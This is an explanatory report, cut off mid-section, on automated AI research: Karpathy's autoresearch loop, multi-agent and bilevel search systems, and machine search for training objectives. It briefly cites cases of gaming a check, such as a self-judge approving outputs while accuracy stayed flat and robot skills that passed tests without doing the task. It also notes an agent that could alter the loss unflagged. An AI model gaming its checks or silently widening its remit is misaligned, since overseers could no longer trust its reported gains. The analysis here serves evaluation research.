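# Automated AI research within a fixed recipe and automated search for new objectives and paradigms: is the second needed for very capable AI?

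## What the two kinds of automated AI research change

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. In its common form, called auto-research, an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs code over many steps) proposes a change to how a model learns, trains a copy with that change, and keeps the change if a score goes up. People choose the score and the general approach within which the agent works. A more ambitious search would also revise the training objective, the score used to measure progress, or the whole approach. This has no settled name, but auto-meta-research is a descriptive label for it.

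AI forecasters disagree about whether auto-meta-research is needed to reach transformative capability, which is the ability to do most intellectual work, including AI research, at or above expert level. Some expect automated tuning to get today's language models there. Others expect tuning to stall or become far too expensive first. Current systems' strengths and weaknesses also divide roughly along the line between the two kinds of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

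### The parts of a training recipe

A training recipe is everything that turns data and computing power into a model. For example, a small language model might have 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its architecture specifies how many layers it has and how each layer combines its inputs with the parameters. Its data is web text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

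The training objective is the quantity that training pushes the model to improve. At first this is next-token prediction, in which the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39 when p = 0.25 and 0.69 when p = 0.5. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss over all the text as small as possible.

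The optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. For each parameter w, it computes the gradient g, which is how fast the loss would rise if w grew slightly, and then changes w to w − ηg, where the step size η is the learning rate. The schedule sets how η rises and falls during the run, how much text goes into each step and when to stop.

After this stage the model continues text fluently but solves few problems, so the recipe adds another stage, rewarded problem-solving. For example, the model writes eight answers to a short arithmetic problem, and a program scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. Arithmetic suits this stage because it is a verifiable task, meaning that a machine can reliably check the result. A common way to learn from such rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a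 survey of self-improving AI, traces GRPO to the DeepSeekMath project. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so it doesn't need a separate model to estimate how good an answer ought to be. In the standard version, each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

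A procedure like this, by which experience changes a model, is a learning rule. The order of the stages is part of the recipe because the reward stage cannot come first. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, and an untrained model would get almost every answer wrong.

### Objective and metric

People judge how good the finished model is with a separate evaluation metric, such as the share it solves of 500 arithmetic problems that were not in the training data.

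The metric and the training objective can change separately, though they are easy to confuse, partly because they sometimes share a formula. Researchers often judge a language model by its next-token loss on fresh text, which is the training objective computed on different data. If someone adds a term to the objective that rewards the model for also predicting the token after next, the same 500 arithmetic problems can still show whether the change helped. If someone instead replaces those problems with logic puzzles, training is unchanged, though a different recipe may now score best.

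Automated search complicates this because it optimises the test score, even though no model is trained on the 500 test problems. When a search trains a thousand models and keeps the top scorer, some of that model's lead is luck. If all thousand models were equally good, each with an independent 60% chance of solving any given problem, the top scorer would get around 67%.

For this reason, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of 114 studies of self-improving systems, separates the signal that guides a search from an audit. An audit checks the claimed gain with tasks and graders that played no part in the search. The paper cites a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs while hidden accuracy stayed flat, and a robotics study in which changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests but the robot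 never completed the target task.

A metric can also fail more broadly when it is a proxy, an easily obtained measurement that stands in for the result that matters. Even a careful audit of the proxy does not measure that result. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) includes this problem in an economic model by separating narrow from broad capability. In that model, AI systems may get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at the wider range of economically valuable work.

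### Four things that a search can revise

We can classify any automated search by which of these parts it may change. The levels below are ordered by how much people hand over to the search, from least to most.

| Level | What the search may revise | In the small model | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recipe settings and code | Learning rate, number of layers, speed of the training code | Search procedure, objective, metric, paradigm |
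| 2 | The search procedure | Which experiment to run next, when to abandon a line of work | Objective, metric, paradigm |
| 3 | The training objective or learning rule | A loss over several future tokens, a replacement for the GRPO formula | Metric, paradigm |
| 4 | The evaluation metric and the paradigm | A score for how fast the model learns new puzzles, a system that is no longer a text predictor | A budget and some broad purpose |

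Auto-research covers levels 1 and 2, and auto-meta-research covers levels 3 and 4. A paradigm, such as large language models, is a family of recipes that share basic assumptions about what to train, what to train it on, and what objective to train it towards.

Level 1 is the familiar case. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, as *The Age of Auto Research, and Other Certainties* describes it, an agent edits code, runs a short experiment, and keeps or reverts the edit according to a fixed metric. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, defines the comparison precisely. Let L₀ be the starting model, P a training procedure and J the evaluation. A new procedure P′ is better than P if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)), given the same resources. Both procedures have to start from the same model, since otherwise a better result might come from a better starting model.

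Level 2 research tests whatever produces the recipes. Liu and colleagues call this the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. One improver beats another if the recipes it produces from the same record of past failures score higher on J, which makes improvers slow to test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an agent that revises the procedure that sets its own selection rules. A trial training run is enough to judge a single new rule, but judging a new procedure for making rules takes trial improvement cycles, all under the same external criteria and total budget. Guo (2026), in *Dream-RSI*, avoids some of this work by using the history of earlier discoveries as a simulator. The system tries new exploration strategies on the recorded history, where feedback takes little compute, and then uses the better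 strategy on live problems. The underlying coding agent does not change.

A better model is not necessarily better at making further improvements, and the literature is weak on this point. Chen and colleagues' census includes 26 studies that claim an improved improvement procedure, but only 4 of them compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget. Reports of systems that "improve how they improve" therefore deserve less weight unless they include that comparison.

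The two nested searches, called the inner and outer loop, are easiest to see at Level 3. In the small model, an outer loop might write fifty candidate learning rules. For each rule, an inner loop trains a fresh copy of the model, and the outer loop then ranks the rules by how many of the 500 problems the copies solve. The training objective differs between candidates, but the outer loop scores them all by the same yardstick J. So a search can rewrite the training objective and still be judged by a test that people chose.

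Level 4 takes that away. If the search replaces J with J′, a higher score on J′ doesn't show whether the replacement was wise. Changing the paradigm tends to change the metric too, which is why they share a level. For instance, next-token loss on fresh text is undefined for a system that assigns no probabilities to text. Chen and colleagues likewise separate changes to the evaluator or the definition of success from changes to the improver. In *Generalized Agent Iteration*, Yuan (2026) asks whether a self-improving system's improving mechanism is part of the agent and whether its standard of success is grounded outside the agent. Depending on the standard, Yuan classes the system as anchored, drifting in its goals or fully self-referential. A level 4 search could in principle stay anchored if people kept some way of judging the new metrics it proposed.

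### Where the border blurs

A real search can move between the levels in the table. An agent with permission to edit the whole training script can edit the line that computes the loss, which turns a level 1 search into a level 3 search, and the change may go unflagged. Some ordinary settings are also hard to assign to one level. Weight decay, a routine setting that keeps parameters small, is in its simplest form an extra penalty in the loss, so tuning it changes the objective slightly. Doubling the share of computer code in the training text changes what the model has to predict, even though the loss formula stays the same.

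A new objective also doesn't always mean a new paradigm. The small model's two stages have different objectives, yet most people would call it a language model after each stage. A level 3 search can therefore stay entirely within the present paradigm.

Authors also draw their lines in different places. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) counts any lasting change to the improvement mechanism as a "meta-level" update. Its examples include changes to the objective, the update rule, the training configuration and the curriculum (the order in which a system meets its tasks). The last two would sit at level 1 in the table. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, is narrower and excludes adjustments that a procedure makes as part of its normal operation. An optimiser that keeps running statistics on its gradients, for example, is following its instructions without changing them.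 That exclusion seems right, since without it nearly every training run would count as a search over learning rules.

The phrase "outer loop" causes more confusion than any of these cases, because writers use it for everything from level 2 to level 4. A system that reorders its own experiments has an outer loop, and so would a system that invents a successor to language models. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) also distinguishes between systems where the procedure that revises the update mechanism is fixed and systems where that procedure can revise itself. Saying that a system has an outer loop is therefore not very informative without saying what the loop may and may not change.

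### Other names for the same ground

The term "auto-meta-research" is rare in the literature, and the nearest terms each cover only part of it. In-paradigm research improves recipes without leaving the paradigm, and the writer Thane Ruthenis argues that such work will fall short. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, usually means an outer loop that adjusts how an inner loop learns while people hold the outer score fixed, which puts it mostly at level 3. AI-generating algorithms, Jeff Clune's term, are searches that would produce architectures, learning rules and training environments together. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) connects self-improvement research with meta-learning, program search and AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning.

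Recursive self-improvement, the most popular of these names, refers to a system whose gains make it better at producing further gains, and it is not tied to any one level. A coding agent that keeps refining its own search strategy against a fixed benchmark may be recursive without ever changing an objective. A plain evolutionary program that tries out loss functions is doing auto-meta-research, but it may never get better at it.

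The same mismatch affects *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a well-known roadmap published in September 2026 by thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), AI at the roadmap's Level 1 carries out upgrades that people designed, and at Level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and chooses how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4 the AI also chooses what to learn next and how to keep adjusting once it is in use. A Level 5 system can rewrite the process by which it improves. The researchers placed 75.4% of 491 existing papers at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at Level 5.

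The roadmap's levels measure who controls the improvement process. Even at Level 5, the highest, people can set every objective and protect the evaluations, so those 29 papers are not evidence that AI systems are searching for new paradigms. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also points out that who controls the process is a separate question from how strong the evidence of improvement is.

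### What "needed" could mean

People who argue over whether transformative capability needs auto-meta-research often have different claims in mind, and evidence that bears on one may not bear on another.

The strictest version of the claim is that no improvement to the present recipe can reach transformative capability, however much is spent. A single transformative system built on the present recipe would refute this. Supporting it is harder because nobody can try every recipe in the paradigm. The best available evidence would be a failure that persists as models grow and improvements accumulate. The claim also depends on what counts as "the present recipe". If adding the reward stage to next-token prediction counts as improving the recipe, then the recipe has already absorbed one new objective and might absorb more. If it counts as leaving the recipe, the claim becomes easier to defend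 but much less interesting.

A milder reading is that the present recipe could produce very capable AI, but only with an impractical amount of computing power. Suppose each halving of a model's error rate takes ten times the computing power. Going from 16% errors to 1% takes four halvings, and so 10,000 times the computing power. Whether that is out of reach depends on how fast auto-research makes training more efficient compared with how fast the requirement grows, so this reading could be true in one decade and false in the next. It also depends on how much computing power a search over objectives and paradigms would use, since that search has to train many models to judge its candidates.

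On the third reading, new paradigms are required and machines, not people, must find them. The second claim does not follow from the first, because people devised the present paradigm and might devise the next one, perhaps with AI agents running the experiments. The second claim needs a further reason, such as a space of candidates too large or too strange for human researchers to search in a reasonable time. Someone who thinks that language models have a hard ceiling, but expects a human team to find what comes after them, accepts the ceiling reading and rejects this one.

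## How automated research works when the goal is fixed

Auto-research needs only a simple setup. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a version that runs on one graphics processor (GPU) and trains a model small enough to test in minutes. Later systems add more agents, more hardware and sometimes a second loop, but keep its basic structure.

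### One file to edit, one number to lower

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has three files that matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads the training text, trains the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and contains the evaluation code. The agent may not change it.
- `train.py` contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it, including the architecture and the batch size, which is how many tokens the model processes before each update of its parameters.
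- `program.md` contains plain-English instructions for the agent. Only the human edits it.

Each experiment trains a model for five minutes of wall-clock time, excluding start-up, regardless of what the agent has changed. One GPU can therefore run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits that the model would need to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. It comes from the next-token loss:

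bits per byte = (total loss over the text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Measuring loss per byte keeps the comparison fair between models with different vocabularies. Suppose one model's tokens average 4.8 bytes and its loss is 3.3 per token, while another's tokens average 3.6 bytes and its loss is 2.6 per token. The second model has a lower loss per token but a higher loss per byte, at 1.04 bits against 0.99.

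The whole loop fits in a few lines:

```
best_code  = train.py
best_score = train_and_score(best_code)        # five minutes
history    = []

repeat until stopped:
    edit  = agent(program.md, best_code, history)
    trial = apply(edit, best_code)
    score = train_and_score(trial)             # scoring code is locked
    if score < best_score:
        best_code, best_score = trial, score   # keep
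    else:
        discard trial                          # revert
    add (edit, score) to history
```

This is greedy hill climbing. The agent always builds on the best version so far, so it throws away a change that hurts on its own but would help alongside another, unless it tries the two together. The basic loop also never re-runs a change it has kept, so one lucky run can lock in a useless edit.

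Karpathy chose the five-minute limit because it makes experiments comparable even when the model's size changes, and because the agent ends up with the best recipe for the machine it is running on. However, results from different machines are not comparable. The limit also favours changes that improve results early in training. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the user herf asked how to tell whether a change that speeds up the first five minutes worsens the final result of a long run. The user gwern agreed that a greedy search can go wrong in this way. He suggested fitting a curve to each run's loss, extrapolating it, and occasionally reviving discarded candidates for longer runs.

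### Seven hundred experiments, twenty changes

Karpathy tried the method on nanochat, his larger project for training small chat models. *nanochat* (2025) keeps a leaderboard for "time to GPT-2", the clock time that eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on the CORE test. CORE combines 22 evaluations, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, and GPT-2 scores 0.2565 on it.

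*Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026), a commentary on Karpathy's announcement, reports that the agent worked on a 12-layer model for about two days, tried about 700 changes, and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. Karpathy then applied these changes to a 24-layer model. Their benefits added up, and the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

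The transfer to the larger model is the best evidence that the improvements were real, since changes that helped a 12-layer model only by luck would not speed up a 24-layer one. The leaderboard also uses CORE, a different score from the one that guided the search. This is close to an audit in Chen and colleagues' sense, although the two scores are closely related.

Most of the larger changes corrected oversights. In a language model's attention layers, each token assigns weights to the tokens before it. Nanochat normalised the quantities used to compute those weights but did not rescale them afterwards, so attention spread too evenly. The agent found a multiplier that sharpened it. The agent also added regularisation, which keeps parameters from fitting noise, to a group of parameters called the value embeddings, which had none. It increased how much of the preceding text certain layers could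 use, and adjusted the optimiser's settings, the weight decay schedule and the parameters' starting values. Karpathy had done this kind of work by hand for about twenty years and had already tuned nanochat carefully. He told his followers that the improvements were real but not novel or groundbreaking research.

On March 4, just before the agent's run, Karpathy and the contributor ddudek switched nanochat to a different training dataset. This one human decision cut the leaderboard's time to GPT-2 from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, more than twice the reduction from the agent's twenty changes. The agent could not have made this change in the published version of autoresearch, because the data are in the locked file.

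Other people have reported gains outside nanochat. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran 37 experiments overnight on a model for internal company data and got a 19% improvement. Kahn also points out that the agent in autoresearch adjusts a separate, much smaller model rather than itself, in a program of 630 lines. Karpathy concedes that the training code of a frontier model is far more complex, but regards this as an engineering problem. He expects every leading laboratory to have swarms of agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas on larger ones.

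### Would ordinary tuning have found the same changes?

Some readers thought Karpathy had reinvented hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that are set before training, and researchers have long used programs to choose them. In Bayesian optimisation, for example, a program fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings, tries a promising combination, updates the model and repeats. The Hacker News user janalsncm accepted that an agent could in theory come up with new techniques, but argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the changes the agent actually made much faster "if properly parameterized".

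Karpathy called this kind of criticism short-sighted. He replied that the agent learns from each experiment before it plans the next, uses tools and can change the code in any way. He conceded that, without more specific instructions, the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning, and that he had briefly considered calling the project "autotune". Critics also told him that Google and Microsoft had done such things for years under the name AutoML. According to Kahn, Karpathy answered that older neural architecture search, the automated design of models, was "totally useless by comparison".

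The objection holds for the optimiser settings and the weight decay schedule, which any tuner could have searched. It is weaker for the attention multiplier, because a tuner can adjust only the numbers it is given, and nobody had noticed that this one was missing. The condition "if properly parameterized" assumes that someone has already found and listed such numbers. A fair test would run both methods from the same starting recipe with the same number of GPU-hours, but neither side of the exchange offered one.

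A second round of autoresearch gave Karpathy better evidence that the agent could do more than tune hyperparameters. He told it to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. Time to GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Besides more tuning, the agent wrote new architecture code, and two of its additions helped: a "smear gate", which mixes a little of the previous token into the current one, and a "backout" connection, which lets the model subtract an earlier layer's output near the end. But both came from the project Karpathy had pointed to, so the agent did useful research work by adapting other people's ideas to a new codebase, but it didn't invent them.

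### More agents and a shared record

The simplest way to scale up the loop is to add hardware. In the autoresearch run discussed on Hacker News, the agent had 16 GPUs, so it could try about a dozen changes at once and notice when two of them worked well together. It reached the single-GPU result in an eighth of the time. The user rfw300 pointed out that this took twice as many GPU-hours. When experiments run at the same time, the agent cannot use the results of one to plan another, so some of them are wasted.

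*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the recipe among specialist agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7. One agent handles only the architecture, for instance, and another only the optimiser. Each session starts with a shared record of the current best recipe, recent scores and the reasons for recent failures. The specialist writes down a hypothesis, edits the code and submits a trial. A program that the agents cannot edit then measures the result and adds it to the record. After launch, no human chose an experiment or repaired a failed one.

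The team ran this system on three tasks. In Parameter Golf, a challenge set by OpenAI, the goal is to build the best text predictor that fits into 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes on eight H100s. NanoChat-D12 uses the 12-layer nanochat model with a 90-minute limit. In CIFAR-10 Airbench96, the goal is to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible.

| Task | Score | Start | End | Trials | Improvements |
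|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Training time | 26.36 s | 25.15 s | 97 | 4 |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 beat the best score so far and 592 ran properly without beating it. The other 560 crashed, exceeded a size or time limit, or missed the accuracy target.

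The 38.7% gain on NanoChat-D12 is real and far larger than the others, but it mostly shows agents making full use of a 90-minute time limit. The original model used a repeating pattern of three layers that look back over a short window and one that looks back over the full text. On the team's software, the short-window layers ran on a slow code path. An agent noticed this and gave every layer the full window, which let all twelve use a fast path. The instructions for autoresearch already advised people with smaller machines to try this for the same reason. Later agents used the time saved, and whatever else the limit allowed, to train on more text, and the target ratio of data to model size rose from 12 to 130. The largest single jump, 0.0334 of the total gain of 0.0626, came from a bigger token budget, while the one late change to the model's structure added 0.0003.

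Parameter Golf is a better example of agents learning from failure. One trial added a "z-loss", a penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from drifting. It performed well but was 2,056 bytes over the size limit. The exact excess was in the record, and a later trial freed enough space elsewhere in the program to make the idea a valid improvement.

Ning and colleagues compared four versions of the design on Parameter Golf to find out which parts mattered, giving each version 200 trials from the same starting recipe.

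| Version | Final bits per byte | Improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared record | 1.0731 | 16 |
| Ten identical agents with a shared record | 1.0745 | 10 |
| One general agent | 1.0754 | 14 |
| Ten specialists without the record | 1.0774 | 3 |

Each row is a single run, so the gaps between the top three are weak evidence about how best to organise agents. The effect of removing the record is more convincing. Without it, the agents made their last improvement at trial 75 and ran 125 more trials without another. They exceeded the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of trials, against 19% with the record, because agents starting a new session could not tell that the current best recipe was already close to that limit.

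Specialisation did make the proposals more varied. The researchers grouped similar hypotheses and computed exp(H), where H is the entropy of the group sizes. This is the number of equal-sized groups that would be just as diverse. The number was about 135 for the specialists and 41 for the ten identical agents, which shared a prompt and so tended to propose similar ideas. The lone agent submitted 35 of its 200 trials on one cluster of ideas, and 32 of those crashed before training began.

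### Searching over ideas

In autoresearch, the agent proposes one edit at a time. Yang's Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a search over research ideas written in plain English. A language model writes a batch of 50 or 80 ideas and turns each into code, with up to two attempts to repair a patch that doesn't fit. A cluster runs the experiments and returns the scores. In the next round, half of the new ideas combine earlier ones that beat the starting recipe, and the other half must differ from what the model has already tried. The share of recombined ideas grows in later rounds.

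Yang tested this on two problems. One was to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The search optimised the loss after 25 minutes of training, and Yang timed only the winning recipe, which reached the fixed loss in 19.7 minutes, down from 35.9. The other was to improve GRPO, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that does school mathematics. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best entry from students in a Stanford graduate class, who had the same assignment and training time, reached 68.8%.

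The standard GRPO rule multiplies each answer's advantage by a ratio, the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. It also clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that no update moves the model too far. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first found that the model learned better without the ratio or the clipping. The simpler rule weights each answer by its reward minus the group's mean reward. The search then tuned the hyperparameters around this rule and reached its best score by the second round.

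Yang had a language model sort all the ideas into hyperparameter changes, which needed only new values for existing settings, and algorithmic changes, which needed new code. The results give some direct evidence on the tuning objection. Most ideas were algorithmic, up to 96% of Claude Opus 4.5's on the GRPO problem. But the 69.4% recipe on that problem counted as hyperparameter tuning, and the best algorithmic idea reached 67.4%. On the speedrun, where the loss started at 3.255, Opus's best algorithmic idea lowered it to 3.141 and its best hyperparameter idea to 3.147. The average algorithmic idea raised the loss. So the models could propose changes that a hyperparameter tuner could not, but the best of those changes did about as well as good tuning.

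With GPT-5 and up to 240 ideas, a search that used feedback from earlier rounds again did better than taking the best of the same number of independent ideas. Yang also tried training the idea-writing model, with experimental results as the reward. This improved the average idea but not the best one, which is a poor result when the aim is discovery.

Yang did not test whether the winning ideas carry over to larger models or other data. The search also picked its GRPO winner from 500 ideas using the same problems on which Yang reports the score, so the winner's 0.6-point lead over the students is weak evidence that it is better.

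### How the loops compare with people

The speedrun is useful because people have worked on it in public for a long time. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, recommends such leaderboards as evidence of how much agents can speed up AI research, because they compare agents' contributions with a record of human progress on a realistic task.

Yang's agents did badly on that comparison. The human record in December 2025 was under 2.1 minutes, more than nine times faster than the agents' 19.7 minutes. But in June 2026 the company Recursive announced that its internal autoresearch system had set the state of the art on nanochat, on the NanoGPT speedrun and on benchmarks for kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. CLS (2026) adds in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that one system achieved all three results without being adapted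 to each task, whereas Ning and colleagues had to choose a new set of specialists for every task.

The two speedrun results differ in their starting points as well as in the strength of the agents. Yang's search started from an old recipe and would have had to rediscover most of what people had learned since. A system that starts from the current record needs only a small further gain to take the lead. Setting a record this way shows that agents can extend the best human work, but not that they could have done that work themselves.

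Different agents can also arrive at different recipes. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had Claude and OpenAI's Codex work on the speedrun autonomously. Both chose variants of the Muon optimiser with retuned schedules. Their latest versions finished within 1% of each other, although Claude had switched off two components that Codex kept.

### Loops that rewrite their own search

All the loops so far follow a search procedure that people designed. Karpathy suggests that people could keep revising the instruction file to find the version that leads to the fastest progress. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) gave a similar job to a language model.

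They describe the task as two nested optimisation problems. Let θ be the training settings and φ the program that searches over them. The outer problem is to choose the φ that minimises F(φ, θ\*(φ)), where θ\*(φ) denotes the settings that minimise the inner loss f(θ, φ). The outer loop therefore looks for the search program that finds the best training settings. The real system only approximates this, because each inner search is limited to 30 experiments.

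The inner loop is Karpathy's, with five-minute runs on a model of about 50 million parameters. After every five experiments, a strategy step looks at the results, freezes settings that have repeatedly failed and writes advice about what to try next. After every ten, the outer loop rewrites the search program in four calls to the model:

1. It reads the program and the results so far, and surveys search methods from neighbouring fields.
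2. It picks the method that best addresses what is going wrong.
3. It specifies how the method will connect to the existing program.
4. It writes the Python code.

If the new code loads, it replaces the old search program. Otherwise, the system goes back to the old one. In a run of 30 experiments, the outer loop acts after the tenth and the twentieth. The same DeepSeek model does all of this.

Qu and Lu ran four versions three times each. The table gives the reduction in bits per byte, so larger is better.

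| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop alone | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.009 ± 0.002 |
| With strategy step | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 ± 0.006 |
| With strategy step and new search code | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.045 ± 0.030 |
| With new search code only | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.034 ± 0.031 |

The inner loop on its own got stuck. In all three runs, it tried a larger batch, which failed, then reduced weight decay and changed the attention pattern, which helped a little. It spent the remaining 27 experiments proposing those two changes again. The strategy step made it explore more settings, but this produced no reliable gain.

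The outer loop wrote three search methods that went into use, all of them known from other fields:

- Tabu search keeps a list of recently tried settings and blocks proposals that come too close to them, until each entry expires.
- A multi-armed bandit treats the settings like a row of slot machines, favouring those that have paid off while still trying the others now and then.
- Orthogonal exploration makes the search vary different settings in turn, so that it cannot fixate on one.

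A fourth method, a Gaussian process regressor of the sort used in Bayesian optimisation, failed to load because the computer lacked a software library.

Nearly all of the benefit came from cutting the batch size. In the runs with tabu search and orthogonal exploration, the inner loop reduced it from 2¹⁹ tokens to 2¹⁸ or 2¹⁷, which allows more parameter updates in five minutes. The original value suited the H100, but Qu and Lu were using an RTX 5090, a consumer card. The inner loop alone never tried a smaller batch because the model kept suggesting a larger one. After the larger batch failed, the strategy step froze the batch size, which also ruled out a smaller one. So the outer loop's new search code led to an ordinary hyperparameter change, one that Karpathy's instructions already recommend for less powerful machines.

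It is also unclear whether the new code caused the discovery. In the version with new search code but no strategy step, two of the three runs found the same batch-size cut, even though the run reports show that the system had not successfully applied or validated the new code. If runs can find the cut without working new code, the other version may also have found it by chance. Qu and Lu acknowledge the problem and call that comparison inconclusive.

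The sample is too small to settle this. The ±0.030 is a standard deviation over three runs. The system found the batch-size cut in two of them and did about as well as the inner loop alone in the third. A t-test comparing the three full-system runs with the three inner-loop runs, allowing for unequal variances, gives a p-value of about 0.17. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.11, so these data are compatible with no benefit. The starting score also varied between repeats, from 1.094 to 1.114, a spread about twice the inner loop's average gain. Qu and Lu say that at least ten runs per version would be necessary. Their headline result, a fivefold improvement, is promising but unconfirmed.

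Another gap in the design is that the outer loop accepts new search code if it loads, without checking whether it searches better. Qu and Lu made that comparison themselves, across the four versions. For the system to do it, the outer loop would have to run the old and new search programs side by side, which would multiply the number of training runs. Currently, the outer loop adds only about three minutes per rewrite to a search that takes two and a half hours.

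Qu and Lu list several systems of this kind that followed the first version of their paper in March 2026. GEAR replaces the single line of improvement with a population of competing research states, and one variant can alter its own controller during a run. In AEvo, a supervising agent edits the procedure that generates candidates rather than proposing them itself.

### What none of the loops can change

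However much these systems rewrite, people chose the number that decides whether a change survives, and it stays the same throughout.

| System | What the agents can rewrite | Fixed metric | Level by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Training script | Bits per byte | 1 |
| Ning and colleagues | Training code for each task | Bits per byte, CORE or training time | 1, and 3 for the loss specialists |
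| Yang | Training code, apart from evaluation | Validation loss or accuracy | 1, and 3 on the GRPO problem |
| Qu and Lu | Training settings and search program | Bits per byte | 2 |

Some of the edits reached level 3. Dropping the ratio and clipping from GRPO changes a learning rule, and the z-loss in Parameter Golf changes a training objective. Agents in the same project also proposed training the model to predict two tokens ahead. This was partly deliberate, since Ning and colleagues assigned a specialist to the loss in both Parameter Golf and CIFAR-10 Airbench96, and Yang's second problem was to improve a learning rule. But the successful edits used ideas researchers already knew. The simplified GRPO rule returns to plain policy gradient, which is decades older. Ning and colleagues also found that their agents combined and transferred known techniques, and that nothing in the trials was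 as novel as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

The fixed metric also limits where the method works. Karpathy claims that a swarm of agents can improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has an efficient proxy, such as the score of a smaller network. Ning and colleagues add that failures have to produce quick and trustworthy feedback, and that the loop is less suited to questions where the evidence is subjective. Bits per byte after five minutes of training easily meets these conditions, but a measure of whether a model could do original research would not.

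Qu and Lu list evaluators among the things a future outer loop might rewrite. But in their own experiment, they could compare four versions of the search only because all four had to lower the same number.

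## Machine search for new training objectives and learning rules

Auto-research agents sometimes change a training objective incidentally, while other systems search directly for objectives and learning rules. People still choose the score used to compare candidates, so these systems are at level 3, below any search that could also revise the score.

### A search inside a search

Let L be a candidate objective, and let θ(L) be the parameters that a model ends up with after training on L for a fixed budget. The inner loop computes θ(L). The outer loop looks for the best objective in its search space S, the set of candidates that it can express:

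L\* = arg max over L in S of J(θ(L))

J is the outer measure, such as a test score. The outer loop can't score a candidate loss L by its own value, because a loss that is always zero would then get the best score, and a model trained on it would learn nothing.

A small example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by acting in an environment such as a game. DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013 to play Atari games, trains a network to estimate Q, the total future reward that follows an action, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. After each action, DQN compares Q with a target Y = r + γ · max Q′, where r is the reward just received and max Q′ is the highest estimate for any action the agent could take next. The loss is δ², where δ = Q − Y.

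Suppose r = 0, γ = 0.99, the best next estimate is 1 and the current estimate is 1.2. Then the target Y is 0.99, the error δ is 0.21 and the plain loss is 0.044. Adding a penalty of 0.1Q raises the loss to 0.164. The two formulas measure different things, so the higher value doesn't make the penalised loss a worse objective. They should be compared by where they push the agent's estimate. The derivative of the plain loss with respect to Q is 2δ, which is zero when Q = 0.99. The derivative of the penalised loss is 2δ + 0.1, which is zero when Q = 0.94, so the agent becomes slightly pessimistic. Each target builds on the estimates for later steps, so these shortfalls add up, as if every reward were 0.05 lower.

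The algebra doesn't show whether pessimism helps, so the outer loop tests it by training agents with each loss on, say, three games and scoring them from 0 to 1. If the plain loss gets 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40 while the penalised loss gets 0.55, 0.60 and 0.35, the totals are 1.20 and 1.50. The outer loop ranks the penalised loss higher, even though it did worse on the third game.

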